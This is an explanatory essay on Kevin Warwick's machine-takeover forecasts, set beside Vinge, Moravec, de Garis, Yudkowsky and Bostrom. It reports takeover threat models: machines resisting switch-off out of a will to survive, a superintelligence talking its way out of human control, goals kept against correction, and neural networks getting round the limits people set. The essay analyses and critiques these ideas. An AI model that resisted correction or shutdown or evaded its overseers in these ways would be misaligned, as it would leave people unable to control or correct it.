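# Kevin Warwick among the machine-takeover writers of the 1990s and later writers on AI risk

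## What did Kevin Warwick predict, and how did he argue for it?

Machine takeover is a future in which machines, not people, decide what happens on Earth. Novelists and film-makers had used the idea for decades when, in the 1990s, a few working scientists began to argue that it would really happen. One of them was Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics (the study of communication and control in people and machines) at the University of Reading in England. He was the one British newspapers were most likely to quote, according to *Professor cyborg*, an October 1999 interview in Salon. Three of his contemporaries made related forecasts: the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains.

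Warwick made his case in a popular book with no mathematics. Century published *March of the Machines*, subtitled "Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World", on 6 March 1997. A slightly revised version followed in 1998 under a milder title, *In the Mind of the Machine: The Breakthrough in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2004 the University of Illinois Press published a paperback that restored the original title but kept the 1998 subtitle. The press still advertised it as a set of "dystopian warnings".

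### The argument in four steps

The day after the book came out, Warwick condensed it into an article for the *Times Higher*, *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997). The reasoning comes down to this:

1. People dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and not because they are stronger or faster.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than people.
3. The more intelligent kind dominates the less intelligent.
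4. So machines will dominate people.

Warwick does not number these steps, and he barely states the third in the article, where he goes from human dominance to a forecast of "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets". He was blunter in *QI*, his 2000 book on the nature of intelligence. "The sword of life is intelligence," he wrote there, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000). He added that people had lived by that sword among other creatures and would die by it in the hands of robots.

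Warwick puts most of his effort into the second step. He grants that machines may never think as people do and may never be conscious, but he denies that this limits their intelligence. He argues that their differences from people will put them ahead. A network, unlike a brain, can spread its decision-making over a wide area. He told Salon that machines already led in speed, memory, logic and mathematical ability, and that they could sense the world in ultrasound, infrared and X-rays.

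His confidence in this step grew quickly. In September 1995 he told a meeting of the British Association that no mathematical or scientific theory ruled out a life form more intelligent than people, so it would be "crazy to say it can't happen". *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995) reported the talk in the *Independent*. Eighteen months later, in the *Times Higher*, he called it certain that machines would become more and more intelligent, and treated human-level machines as a matter of time. The lack of a proof that something is impossible supports the earlier claim much more than the later one.

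### How machines would come to hold power

Warwick's own article raises a difficulty for the third step. He writes that if someone were born with 1,000 times the normal human brainpower, ordinary people could drop this superhuman into the Thames at dead of night and sleep soundly afterwards. So a superior mind needs more than intelligence to dominate. It also needs some way to act on the world and some protection against those who would stop it. Warwick accepts that this applies to machines, and says that without any physical reach, intelligent networks could take over only banking, the Stock Exchange and trade. He therefore devotes a good part of his case to how machines would acquire that reach, arguing that people would give it to them.

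In Warwick's account, the process begins with commerce, because firms automate wherever it is profitable. *In the Mind of the Machine*, A. M. Andrew's (1999) review of the revised edition for the journal *Kybernetes*, highlights his example of computer networks that trade directly on the stock market. These networks pursue goals and act without human checks because checks would slow them down.

Warwick extends the argument to military rivalry. He asks readers to picture a defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless fighters without waiting for a human order. If its owners make it intelligent, it may decide to fire first, particularly when the enemy has an intelligent system too. The side with the better system wins, and a war becomes "a chess game for machines, with humans as the pawns". He replies to the objection that people can switch a machine off by arguing that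 a country which did so in wartime would leave itself defenceless. He likewise thinks the Internet is too large, and too necessary to its users, to switch off.

The remaining driver is survival. Warwick argues that some machines will modify themselves, and that those that develop a will to survive will resist being switched off, even if no designer intended it. Andrew reports a slightly broader claim, that the threat comes from machines that "are given, or evolve, a goal of self-preservation", and that autonomous weapons are likely to have such a goal built in. Later writers reached a similar worry through a different argument, instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will all seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on.

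The arms race is the strongest part of this account because it explains why two governments might leave their machines running even if both saw the danger. The survival argument is weaker because it requires machines that rewrite or copy themselves and vary enough for selection to act on them. In 1997 such machines existed only in very simple forms, some of them in Warwick's own laboratory.

### The Reading robots and the ladder of brains

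Warwick's department built several generations of the "Seven Dwarfs", small wheeled robots with ultrasonic sensors. According to Andrew, they avoided obstacles, looked for a recharging station when they needed one, and improved by learning. Later versions exchanged simple signals and behaved as a group, and some improved over successive generations in an imitation of natural evolution. In the best-known demonstration, a robot in Reading learned to move around a pen and then used the Internet to train another in Buffalo, New York, to do the same.

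Warwick told Salon that some computer scientists had their heads in the sand for believing that people, because they write the program, can always determine what the machine will do. His robots learned, so they "aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do". A later, simpler robot illustrates the point better. Students at Reading built Roger to run a half marathon two metres behind Warwick by tracking an infrared transmitter on his back. Warwick told Tom Abram (2019), in *Professor Kevin Warwick*, an oral history for the Archives of IT, that Roger detected the sun, sped off towards it and crashed at the roadside. Roger was following an infrared source, as it was built to do, but the students wanted it to follow Warwick.

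Warwick's publisher also presented the robots as the first step towards human-level machines. Warwick had made robots with the brainpower of a wasp, the publisher said, and would soon make ones with the brainpower of a cat, and machines as intelligent as people would follow. Moravec, by contrast, based his dates on estimates of computing power. Warwick acknowledged an enormous gulf between the Dwarfs and anything that could challenge humanity, but the comparison with animals makes the gulf look like a few steps. J. Mark Bishop, a former colleague of Warwick's at Reading, objects to this kind of reasoning in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He borrows an image from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus: a monkey that climbs a tree gets a little nearer the moon, yet climbing trees will never take it there. Likewise, building a robot with the brainpower of a wasp doesn't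 show that the same methods will produce one with the brainpower of a cat.

Bishop's other reasons for doubt include the philosophical argument that computation cannot produce consciousness or understanding. This argument carries less weight against Warwick, who had already conceded that his machines might not be conscious. Bishop also asks why a robot with no goals of its own would set out to subjugate anyone, which is a harder question for Warwick. Roger's example shows that a machine can do damage without any such goal, but not that it could conquer people.

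### The year 2050

Warwick's second chapter, "In the Year 2050", describes a world that machines already rule. *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*, an e-mail that Jim Fehlinger (1999) sent to a discussion list, quotes long passages from the 1998 edition. In this world, the machines keep many people as general labourers, because people can follow simple orders and climb into awkward places or cross rough ground. The machines castrate these labourers and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. The labourers sleep in "gulag-like camps" with almost no light and barely enough heat to keep them alive. They start work at age 12 and work nearly 16 hours a day. By 27 or 28 most are worn out, and the machines send them to the incinerator. A few "wild humans" survive, mostly underground, where they hide from the poison gas that the machines spread over whole regions. Andrew notes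 that, in a later chapter, Warwick suggests machines might hunt people for sport or stage gladiatorial fights.

Andrew calls the 2050 chapter a worst case, so it is not quite a forecast. Still, Warwick did argue for expecting harsh treatment, by analogy with livestock. "We can't rely on intelligent robots being nice and generous," he told the British Association, when people are neither to less intelligent creatures. The analogy makes cruelty imaginable but gives little reason to expect this cruelty in particular. Farmers keep animals for meat, milk and labour that they cannot get more cheaply elsewhere, whereas machines as capable as Warwick's would presumably soon build something that climbs better than an exhausted 27-year-old human. Hunting and gladiators are even odder, because they are human amusements and Warwick had insisted that machine minds would be unlike human ones.

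### His dates

Warwick gave different dates in different places. The last row below comes from a 2013 forecast, which an interviewer raised with him six years later in BBVA OpenMind's *in the future we will link our brains with artificial intelligence systems*.

| Stated in | Source | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | Connor | A computer that matches some human thinking, within 50 years | by 2045 |
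| September 1995 | Connor | Takeover could begin by the end of the next century | about 2100 |
| March 1997 | Publisher's description of *March of the Machines* | Robots could be as intelligent as people in 10 years | 2007 |
| 1998 edition | Chapter two, quoted by Fehlinger | Machines already dominant | 2050 |
| October 1999 | Salon | Computer brains with at least the power of human ones, in 20 to 30 years | 2019 to 2029 |
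| 2013 | BBVA OpenMind | A robot brain the size of a human one, in perhaps 10 to 15 years | 2023 to 2028 |

His dates vary partly because he was predicting different things. A computer that matches some human abilities is a smaller achievement than one that matches them all, and a brain of human size need not have human intelligence. But the possible date of takeover also moved forward by half a century between the 1995 talk and the book. The ten-year figure, which is the outlier, is the publisher's wording, and other publicity for the 1997 edition gave a range of ten to fifty years for robots more intelligent than people. The ten-year figure was also wrong, since no such robot existed by 2007, and in 2019 Warwick told Abram that machines had not yet reached human level overall.

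### Does greater intelligence bring dominance?

Andrew was a sympathetic reviewer who thought the warning deserved careful attention. His main criticism is of the third step. He writes that for most of the book Warwick "equates intelligence with the power to dominate". This makes it true by definition that the more intelligent kind dominates. But the second step then has to mean that machines will gain more power to dominate than people have, which is the conclusion Warwick set out to prove, and a list of advantages in memory and arithmetic does not prove it.

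Warwick could avoid this problem by using "intelligence" in its ordinary sense, as skill at learning and solving problems. The third step would then be a real claim about the world, but it would face the objection of the superhuman in the Thames. Andrew observes that Warwick sometimes uses the word in another sense, for instance when he is encouraged by visitors who find his robots lifelike. By 2000, in *QI*, Warwick was describing intelligence as "a complex multi-dimensional facility" and as partly subjective. This view is more careful, but it weakens his argument. If intelligence has many dimensions and no agreed way to weigh them, "more intelligent" no longer ranks people and machines on a single scale, and Warwick would have to say which dimensions bring power.

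Andrew also thinks Warwick compares the wrong parties by setting a machine against a lone brain. In his view, a breakaway group of machines would face people working together with all the machines that remained loyal or under control, so takeover looks less likely. How reassuring this is depends on whether the loyal machines stay loyal, which Andrew does not settle. He himself feared disasters short of takeover, such as machines being used in human wars, or heavy dependence on systems with an unforeseen bug.

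Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, attacked the second step. In a talk at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London in February 2000, *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science*, he set Warwick at one extreme, where AI is easy and coming soon, and the physicist Roger Penrose at the other, where it is impossible. Humphrys thought it was possible but extremely hard. He had explained why more fully in a 1997 talk, *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, which names Warwick's forecast of human-level AI "in our lifetimes". There he compared the field to physics before Newton and said it might need another one or two hundred years, because nobody could see a route from the robots of the day to a human mind. He told anyone afraid of robots to go to a robotics conference and watch them fall over. He also made a more original argument, that much of human intelligence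 lies in language, tools and other people, and that artificial creatures would have to develop their own culture on a planet that is already full.

Warwick seems not to have published a reply to Humphrys. His general answer to critics, in Times Higher Education's *In the news* (2000), was that it is arrogant to argue that people will always be superior in intelligence to machines. When British AI researchers complained that same month about his Royal Institution Christmas lectures, he said only that the lectures were for "exciting kids and people about science", according to Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000). The charge of arrogance may fit Penrose, but it doesn't apply to Humphrys, who never said people would always be superior. Humphrys's argument about timing, though, looks weaker now than it did in 2000. It didn't allow for the way language models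 have taken in a great deal of human culture, which was by training on human text, without a robot society or an infancy.

Another of Humphrys's objections has held up better. He said in 2000 that Warwick "imagines a totalitarian society" but never explains where it is supposed to come from. The arms race partly explains how people would lose control, but not how they would end up in the camps.

### The treaty and the implant

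One of Warwick's two remedies was a treaty. The publisher's descriptions of both the 1997 and the 1998 versions mention an "urgent need for an anti-proliferation treaty", evidently on the model of arms control. His own reasoning shows how hard such a treaty would be to achieve. If a country cannot safely switch off its intelligent weapons while its rivals keep theirs, it cannot safely give them up by treaty either, unless it can check that its rivals have done the same.

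His other remedy, which he continued to support, was to join people to machines. He outlined it in 1995, before any of his implants, when he told the British Association that people would be left behind "unless we work out ways of clipping extra power on to our brains". By 1999, a year after a doctor had put a small transponder in his arm, he was calling the work "a race against time". The hope is that a cyborg, a person whose nervous system is joined to a machine, would share in the machine's intelligence and so keep pace with it, but de Garis rejected this remedy.

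The implant proposal has a weakness on Warwick's own premises. If greater intelligence brings dominance, people with implants will dominate people without them. Warwick saw this, and in a 2013 essay, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics*, he asked whether implants would create an "us and them" that left ordinary people far behind on the evolutionary ladder. He answered that "we'll just have to see". In 2019 he told BBVA OpenMind that society would probably use the technology for financial and political gain and let the inequality grow. It is also unclear who would have been saved, because Warwick had told Salon that a person linked to a computer becomes something different and that "your values and judgment will change".

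### Has he kept to the prediction?

Warwick has broadly kept to his prediction, though he has made it more conditional. His 2013 essay is almost entirely about implants and robots run by cultured brain cells, and he doesn't forecast a takeover in it. He comes closest when he asks whether a robot with a million times as many human neurons as a person would end up making all the decisions. But a year earlier he had told Imanol R.H. (2012), in *Cíborgs. Entrevista con Kevin Warwick*, that if intelligent machines acted independently of people, he could see only a catastrophic outcome.

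In 2019 he gave the fullest later version of his argument. He told Abram that he had two visions of the future. In the good one, people link their brains to artificial ones and to each other, and communicate by thought. In the bad one, they fail to do this, and a network that nobody can switch off makes the decisions and perhaps kills people. His example was still the Internet, as it had been in 1997. His *Times Higher* article had predicted slavery as soon as machines reached a level merely comparable to the human one, but had not explained why that level would be enough. He gave BBVA OpenMind a reason, which was that human intelligence improves slowly, while AI would "shoot ahead" within a few years of drawing level and might then decline to "put up with us still controlling things". He still considered machines more intelligent than people very dangerous and could not rule out the "Terminator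 scenario", but he hoped and half expected that people would upgrade themselves in time. Public statements by Warwick on the subject from after 2019 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the AI systems of the 2020s have changed his mind.

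## How did his case differ from those of Vinge, Moravec and de Garis?

Vinge, Moravec and de Garis all accepted Warwick's second step, that machines will become more intelligent than people. They disagreed with him, and with each other, about what would follow. Vinge thought nobody could foresee it, Moravec looked forward to it, and de Garis expected people to fight a war over whether to allow such machines. Moravec and de Garis also backed the second step with calculations, which Warwick's book lacks.

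### Vinge and the machine that designs its successor

Vinge presented his essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, four years before Warwick's book. The essay built on an idea of the British mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The blogger jefftk (2026) reprints Good's key paragraph in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

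Andrew Smith's 2001 newspaper feature *Alas, mankind, we knew him …* describes the same feedback in terms of Moore's law, the trend by which computer speeds double about every 18 months. If computers took over the engineering once they were good enough, each doubling would make them think twice as fast and so halve the time needed for the next. The first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and the endless series would fit into three years. No real process would follow this sum exactly, because faster thinking doesn't make a factory quicker to build. Justin Rattner, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, told Smith that society also puts "tremendous back pressure" on technology.

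Vinge called the result the singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. He saw four ways to reach it. A single computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network and its users might do so together. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

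Vinge thought human extinction was possible, but he did not claim to know what superhuman minds would want with people. If he is right that such minds are unpredictable, nobody can know enough to write a chapter like Warwick's "In the Year 2050".

Vinge also differed from Warwick on how much physical power a machine needs. Warwick thought that an intelligent network without physical reach could take over only finance and trade. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over a few years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely offer "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. On this view, a machine without physical power could still escape human control through the advice it gave.

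Like Warwick, Vinge favoured joining people to computers, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought it easier to improve existing minds than to build new ones, and hoped this approach would keep people involved. But he doubted that it would be safe, because human beings carry instincts that evolved for deadly competition, and a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an amplified human one. He also did not expect prohibition to work, because each advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first. This objection applies directly to Warwick's treaty, and Warwick's own account of the arms race supports it.

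### Moravec's estimate

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, had spent the 1970s trying to teach a robot to cross a room. By 1979 it succeeded three times out of four but took five hours to travel 90 feet, he told Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*. He came to believe that robots failed mainly for lack of computing power, and he tried to work out how much they needed. He measured it in MIPS, or millions of computer instructions per second. His 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* sets out the calculation, which starts from the human retina because scientists understood that piece of nervous tissue unusually well:

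1. The retina's image-processing layer weighs about 0.02 grams. It checks about a million small regions for edges or motion, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. That is 50,000 MIPS for each gram of tissue.
4. A brain of 1,500 grams would therefore need 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounds to 100 million.

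Moravec estimated that a typical personal computer was at least a million times too weak. Closing that gap would take about 20 doublings. Computer power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, and at that rate the gap would close in 20 years, but he allowed 30 or 40.

The third step is the weakest, since the rest of the brain may not work like the retina. But even if the brain needs ten times as much computing power as Moravec thought, that is only three or four more doublings, which would move the date by a few years. He had raised his figure tenfold since his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

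A harder objection is that computing power is not a mind, and someone still has to find the right program. Moravec accepted that he was making an assumption here, and said it would count against that assumption if robots with as much computing power as a whole brain still could not manage some human or animal skill. Warwick offered no such test for his comparisons with wasps and cats.

Moravec expected four generations of general-purpose robots. The power figures below come from his article and the dates from Platt's interview.

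| Generation | Date | Power in MIPS | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 5,000 | Lizard | Does almost any simple chore it has a program for |
| Second | 2020 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learns from rewards and penalties |
| Third | 2030 | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearses actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2040 | 100 million | Human | Reasons and generalises |

A third-generation robot might explain that it put candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners and it likes to please its owner. The fourth generation would outdo people at everything.

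### Why Moravec welcomed his successors

Moravec's machines gain power through business. Robots take over factory work, then bookkeeping, then management, until companies have no human staff. People live on taxes on these companies, which are programmed to obey human laws. When Platt objected that robot companies might look for loopholes, Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said that writing its laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

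Moravec expected it to fail in the end. Companies would move some operations into space, one would go bankrupt, and its abandoned research robots would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". They would compete, evolve and eventually want the Earth. He predicted that "the takeover will be swift and painless".

He gave several reasons for welcoming this. He thought that people who stayed purely biological would eventually meet a catastrophe they could not survive, and that people are already made mostly of culture. He told Smith that human genes carry a few billion bits of information and human libraries carry trillions, so robots that inherit the libraries are our descendants in the way that matters. Human minds might also survive by being uploaded, or copied into computers. As early as 1987 he wrote of machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our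 descendants". Wright (2026) opens *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* with that passage because many technology leaders now hold similar views.

Smith interviewed both Moravec and Warwick. Moravec laughed and said that people should "just gracefully … bow out". Warwick, by contrast, was worried and wanted to add computer memory and speed to his own brain. "Why can't I have a bit of that?" he asked. He compared ordinary people to cows, which we may like but would not elect as prime minister. Smith attributes a forecast of 20 to 30 years to both men. That is a little early for Moravec, whose four stages were a decade apart and had not yet begun.

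How reasonable Moravec's attitude is depends partly on whether the machines that succeed humans are conscious. The philosopher John Leslie told Smith that machines were more likely to take over with people's blessing than against their wishes. He could accept this if the machines were conscious, but he thought they probably would not be, in which case it would be a disaster. Moravec answered doubts about consciousness by saying that nobody could prove a convincing robot lacked it, but that is a poor reason to hand over the planet.

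The comparison with children has a further problem. Moravec expected his robots to stay interested in people as their ancestors, but he also expected them to evolve rapidly in space while competing with one another. He thought the competition would be fairly benign, because fighting wastes energy. But it would still favour traits that help a machine win, and fondness for its makers may not be one of them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Vinge was kinder, though he told Platt that Moravec was beyond the "wildest extremes" of other technological optimists.

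### De Garis and the war between people

De Garis called a machine vastly more intelligent than people an "artilect", from "artificial intellect". He was building artificial brains himself. In a draft of his book *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), he calls himself "schizophrenic" about this work, because the prospect of making godlike creatures fills him with religious awe but the possible consequences terrify him.

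De Garis put the gap between artilects and people far higher than Moravec did. In a later article, also called *The Artilect War*, he estimates that the brain has 10^11 neurons, each with about 10^4 connections that signal up to 10 times a second, which gives 10^16 bits a second. He then imagines a hand-held computer that stores one bit on each of its 10^24 atoms and can switch each atom in 10^-15 seconds. He puts its speed at roughly 10^40 bits a second, although his figures give 10^39. By his figure, the artilect would be a trillion trillion (10^24) times faster than the brain, and one the size of an asteroid would be faster still.

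The missing factor of ten doesn't matter to de Garis's argument, but the step from processing speed to intelligence does. He noted that the supercomputers of the day were close to the brain's processing rate but "far from being intelligent by human standards". The ratio therefore measures how fast an artilect could switch bits, and he relied on future brain science to turn that speed into intelligence.

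The war does not depend on the exact figure. It requires only that many people come to believe such machines are possible, and de Garis expected them to divide into camps:

- Cosmists want to build artilects, and regard this as humanity's destiny and almost as a religion.
- Terrans want to prevent it, because artilects might decide to exterminate people.
- Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

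The Terran argument is about risk. De Garis considered the hope, close to Moravec's, that artilects would respect people as their parents, and answered that nobody could be certain of it. People swat mosquitoes without thinking about how marvellous they are, and artilects might do the same to people. This claim is more modest than Warwick's and easier to defend, because it requires only that extermination be possible, whereas Warwick expected machines to rule harshly.

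But the same risk gives the Terrans a reason to attack early, while their enemies are still human, because once artilects exist it will be too late to stop them. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, and will arm themselves. De Garis expected the war late in the 21st century and thought it would kill billions. He extrapolated this number from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, and three wars are very thin evidence for it. His argument about the first strike is better, and resembles Warwick's arms race, except that the machines need not do anything.

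De Garis's scheme also explains why he rejected Warwick's remedy. Some Cyborgs argue that if everyone became an artilect, there would be nothing left to fight about. De Garis replied that Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect. By his figures, adding a handful of artilect matter to the brain would make a person almost entirely machine, at least in processing power. As cyborgs became common, the Terrans would grow more alarmed and strike sooner. His objection would fail if nearly everyone became cyborgs at once, but Warwick expected access to be unequal.

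### Was Warwick a Terran?

De Garis and Warwick met at a debate in Zurich on 22 March 2000. This account comes from an old copy of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis*, which cites de Garis's own website, so it is second-hand and gives only his side. He announced the meeting as the "first shot" in the artilect war, with himself as the Cosmist and Warwick as the Terran. In the passage Wikipedia quotes, de Garis says he asked Warwick which he was. When Warwick said he was against building artilects, de Garis "felt a shiver go up my spine", because it reminded him of how the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks had started with a debate and ended in a civil war.

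According to Wikipedia, Warwick belongs with de Garis's Cyborgs, and this is mostly right. He did share the Terrans' policy, since he had called for a treaty against intelligent machines. But Terrans want to keep humanity as it is and Warwick did not, so they would try to kill him if de Garis's war ever came. DW's *The Weird Metamorphosis of Kevin Warwick, World's First Cyborg* (2002) quotes him as writing that being born human was "an accident of fate", a condition he thought people had the power to change.

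De Garis's question to Warwick may have been mistaken in offering only two answers. De Garis's 2001 draft also introduces the dispute as one between two major groups. Warwick reportedly called de Garis's scenario a "hellish nightmare" like those in the *Terminator* films, and Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis* repeats the remark. That criticism is somewhat inconsistent with Warwick's own 2050 chapter.

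### The four side by side

| | What drives the change | Date | Who fights whom | Welcome? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick | Commerce, military rivalry and machines' will to survive | Perhaps 2050 | Machines against people | No | A treaty, and implants |
| Vinge | Minds that design better minds | 2005 to 2030 | Unpredictable | Unsure | Amplified human intelligence |
| Moravec | Cheap computing and the market for robots | Human level by 2040 | Hardly anyone, as takeover is quick | Yes | Laws for robot companies, then make way |
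| De Garis | Atomic-scale computing, brain science and rivalry between states | War after 2050 | Terrans against Cosmists and Cyborgs | Torn | None he trusted |

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that most of these writers' books follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, people suffer in a corrupt world until God replaces it with a perfect one and gives them glorified bodies. In what Geraci calls Apocalyptic AI, people suffer from short lives and slow brains until evolution produces a world of intelligent machines, where uploaded minds live for ever. His main authors are Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he lists Warwick and de Garis, but not Vinge, among their supporters.

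Geraci notes only one difference, that Warwick expects people to become cyborgs and keep their bodies instead of uploading their minds. He passes over a second difference. He writes that these authors consider the change morally good as well as inevitable, but the 2050 Warwick describes has labour camps and no salvation. Warwick's book is apocalyptic more in the everyday sense than in Geraci's.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

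Vinge's dates have held up well so far. The period he predicted runs until 2030, and jefftk reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027, in response to progress in automating AI research. Warwick's 1999 estimate that computers would reach human-level power between 2019 and 2029 also looks much more plausible than it did ten years ago. De Garis expected computers to store one bit on each atom by about 2020, and they are still far from doing so, though the war he predicted is not due for decades.

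Moravec's hardware forecast was good. A single high-end graphics card can now do about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, roughly his figure for the brain, although an arithmetic operation is not quite the same as one of his instructions. In April 2026, aged 77, he gave his first interview in many years. A Chinese account of it, Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), reports his view that AI is broadly on track and will not take much longer.

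AI took a different route from the one Moravec expected, though. He thought robots would learn to see and move first, and that reasoning would come last, from the descendants of theorem provers. Instead, language models learned to converse and reason from text, without bodies, while robots lagged. Moravec had hoped for versatile household robots by 2010, and he now says that his current robot vacuum cleaner is the first to do what he expected in the 1980s. Warwick's Seven Dwarfs belonged to the same tradition, but his case depended on it less because he also expected danger from computer networks. De Garis thought that ever-smarter household robots would alarm the public. People, including jefftk, are already marching for AI regulation, though presumably few of them have such a robot at home.

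Moravec had not taken neural networks seriously, even though Geoffrey Hinton was developing them down the same corridor. According to Huxiu, he thinks their success changes how machines will take over from people. He had assumed that people would program every detail of a machine's motives, and he expected his robot children to love us because someone had programmed them to. But neural networks develop their abilities from data, and he has noticed that they already find ways round the limits people set for them. He still believes that people will have to make way for machines.

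## How does the alignment argument of Yudkowsky and Bostrom differ from his?

Warwick, Vinge, Moravec and de Garis wrote about machines that would become more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, mostly assumed such machines would be built. They asked what goals the machines would have and whether their makers could choose those goals. Researchers now call this the alignment problem, the problem of how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

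Warwick's account of the machines' motives is the least developed part of his case. He gave two main reasons to expect hostile machines: some would happen to acquire a will to survive, and people treat less intelligent animals badly. Yudkowsky and Bostrom reject the second reason and replace the first.

### Yudkowsky's change of view

Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. In the late 1990s he was a leading voice on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report on a debate between four of its veterans, describes him as a former evangelist. In blog posts from 2008, he recalled assuming that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence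 Research Institute, to build advanced AI.

By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer thought that intelligence would automatically bring good behaviour. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how to design an AI that would benefit people, and argued that most writers went wrong by imagining machines with human feelings. If you punch a man in the nose, his blood races and he hits back, but a young AI that was punched might conclude only that it should not stand there next time. Retaliation is a complicated instinct that evolution built into people, and it won't appear in a program by itself. Yudkowsky thought the same of selfishness. Evolution selected mainly among individuals, so human drives centre on the individual who has them, but a designed mind need not value itself at all.

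A less reassuring footnote in the same work describes an AI that runs a city's traffic and has no other goal. It might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds. It would be an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad". Such a machine is dangerous without the cruelty in Warwick's 2050 chapter.

The point about selfishness doesn't fully answer Warwick's claim that machines would have a will to survive, because he had in mind machines that modify themselves and compete. Yudkowsky accepted that friendliness would be harder to achieve through directed evolution, and that very cheap computing could make directed evolution a practical way to build an AI. On this point, the two men differ mainly over how people would build intelligent machines.

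Yudkowsky (2006) sharpened the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted for a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008. He describes a "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", in which someone concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. This ignores whether it would want to. His first serious example is the argument that we should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity. Warwick's third step, that the more intelligent kind dominates the less intelligent, also ignores what the more intelligent kind would want.

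But Yudkowsky agrees with Warwick that intelligence is the source of human power, and he would not be much reassured by Warwick's superhuman in the Thames. He writes that people who think intelligence is no match for a gun talk as if guns had grown on trees. In his view, they picture a clever person among other people, when the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is a dot on the scale from amoeba to human. This defends the link between intelligence and power better than Warwick did, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because even a very superior mind needs time to invent weapons, and those around it may act first.

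Yudkowsky also thinks it is a mistake to predict what AIs in general will do. He writes that any two designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. In his view, the task is to choose one particular mind whose effects would be good and build it.

### Paperclips and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave the argument its standard example. A well-meaning team makes a mistake and designs a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Mindplex reports that both Yudkowsky and the futurist Anders Sandberg think they may have thought of the example first. Bostrom found it just as conceivable that a superintelligence would have the goal of serving humanity and no desire to rebel. On his view, whether machines turn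 out as harsh as Warwick feared depends on what their makers build into them.

Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence with a clear top goal would keep it, because it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. In the same way, a true friend will not take steps to become someone who wants to hurt you. Yudkowsky makes the same point by saying he would refuse a pill that would make him enjoy murder. A stable goal is good if the makers get it right at the start, but if they get it wrong, the machine will resist correction.

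In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed these ideas into two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and this skill can serve one end as well as another. A superintelligence could therefore want nothing except to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

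The natural objection is that such an intelligent being would see how pointless this was. Bostrom can cite David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But even if Hume was wrong, it would be enough for the machine to have a desire strong enough to override any moral beliefs it formed. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his later book, notes how much he relies on the possibility of final goals that are both overwhelming and stable. Few people have goals like that, and it is an open question whether trained machines will.

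The thesis is only about which goals are possible, not how likely bad ones are. Bostrom thought that a goal such as calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build into an AI than human values. That is less obvious now that language models learn a lot about human values from text, although a system can know what people value without pursuing it.

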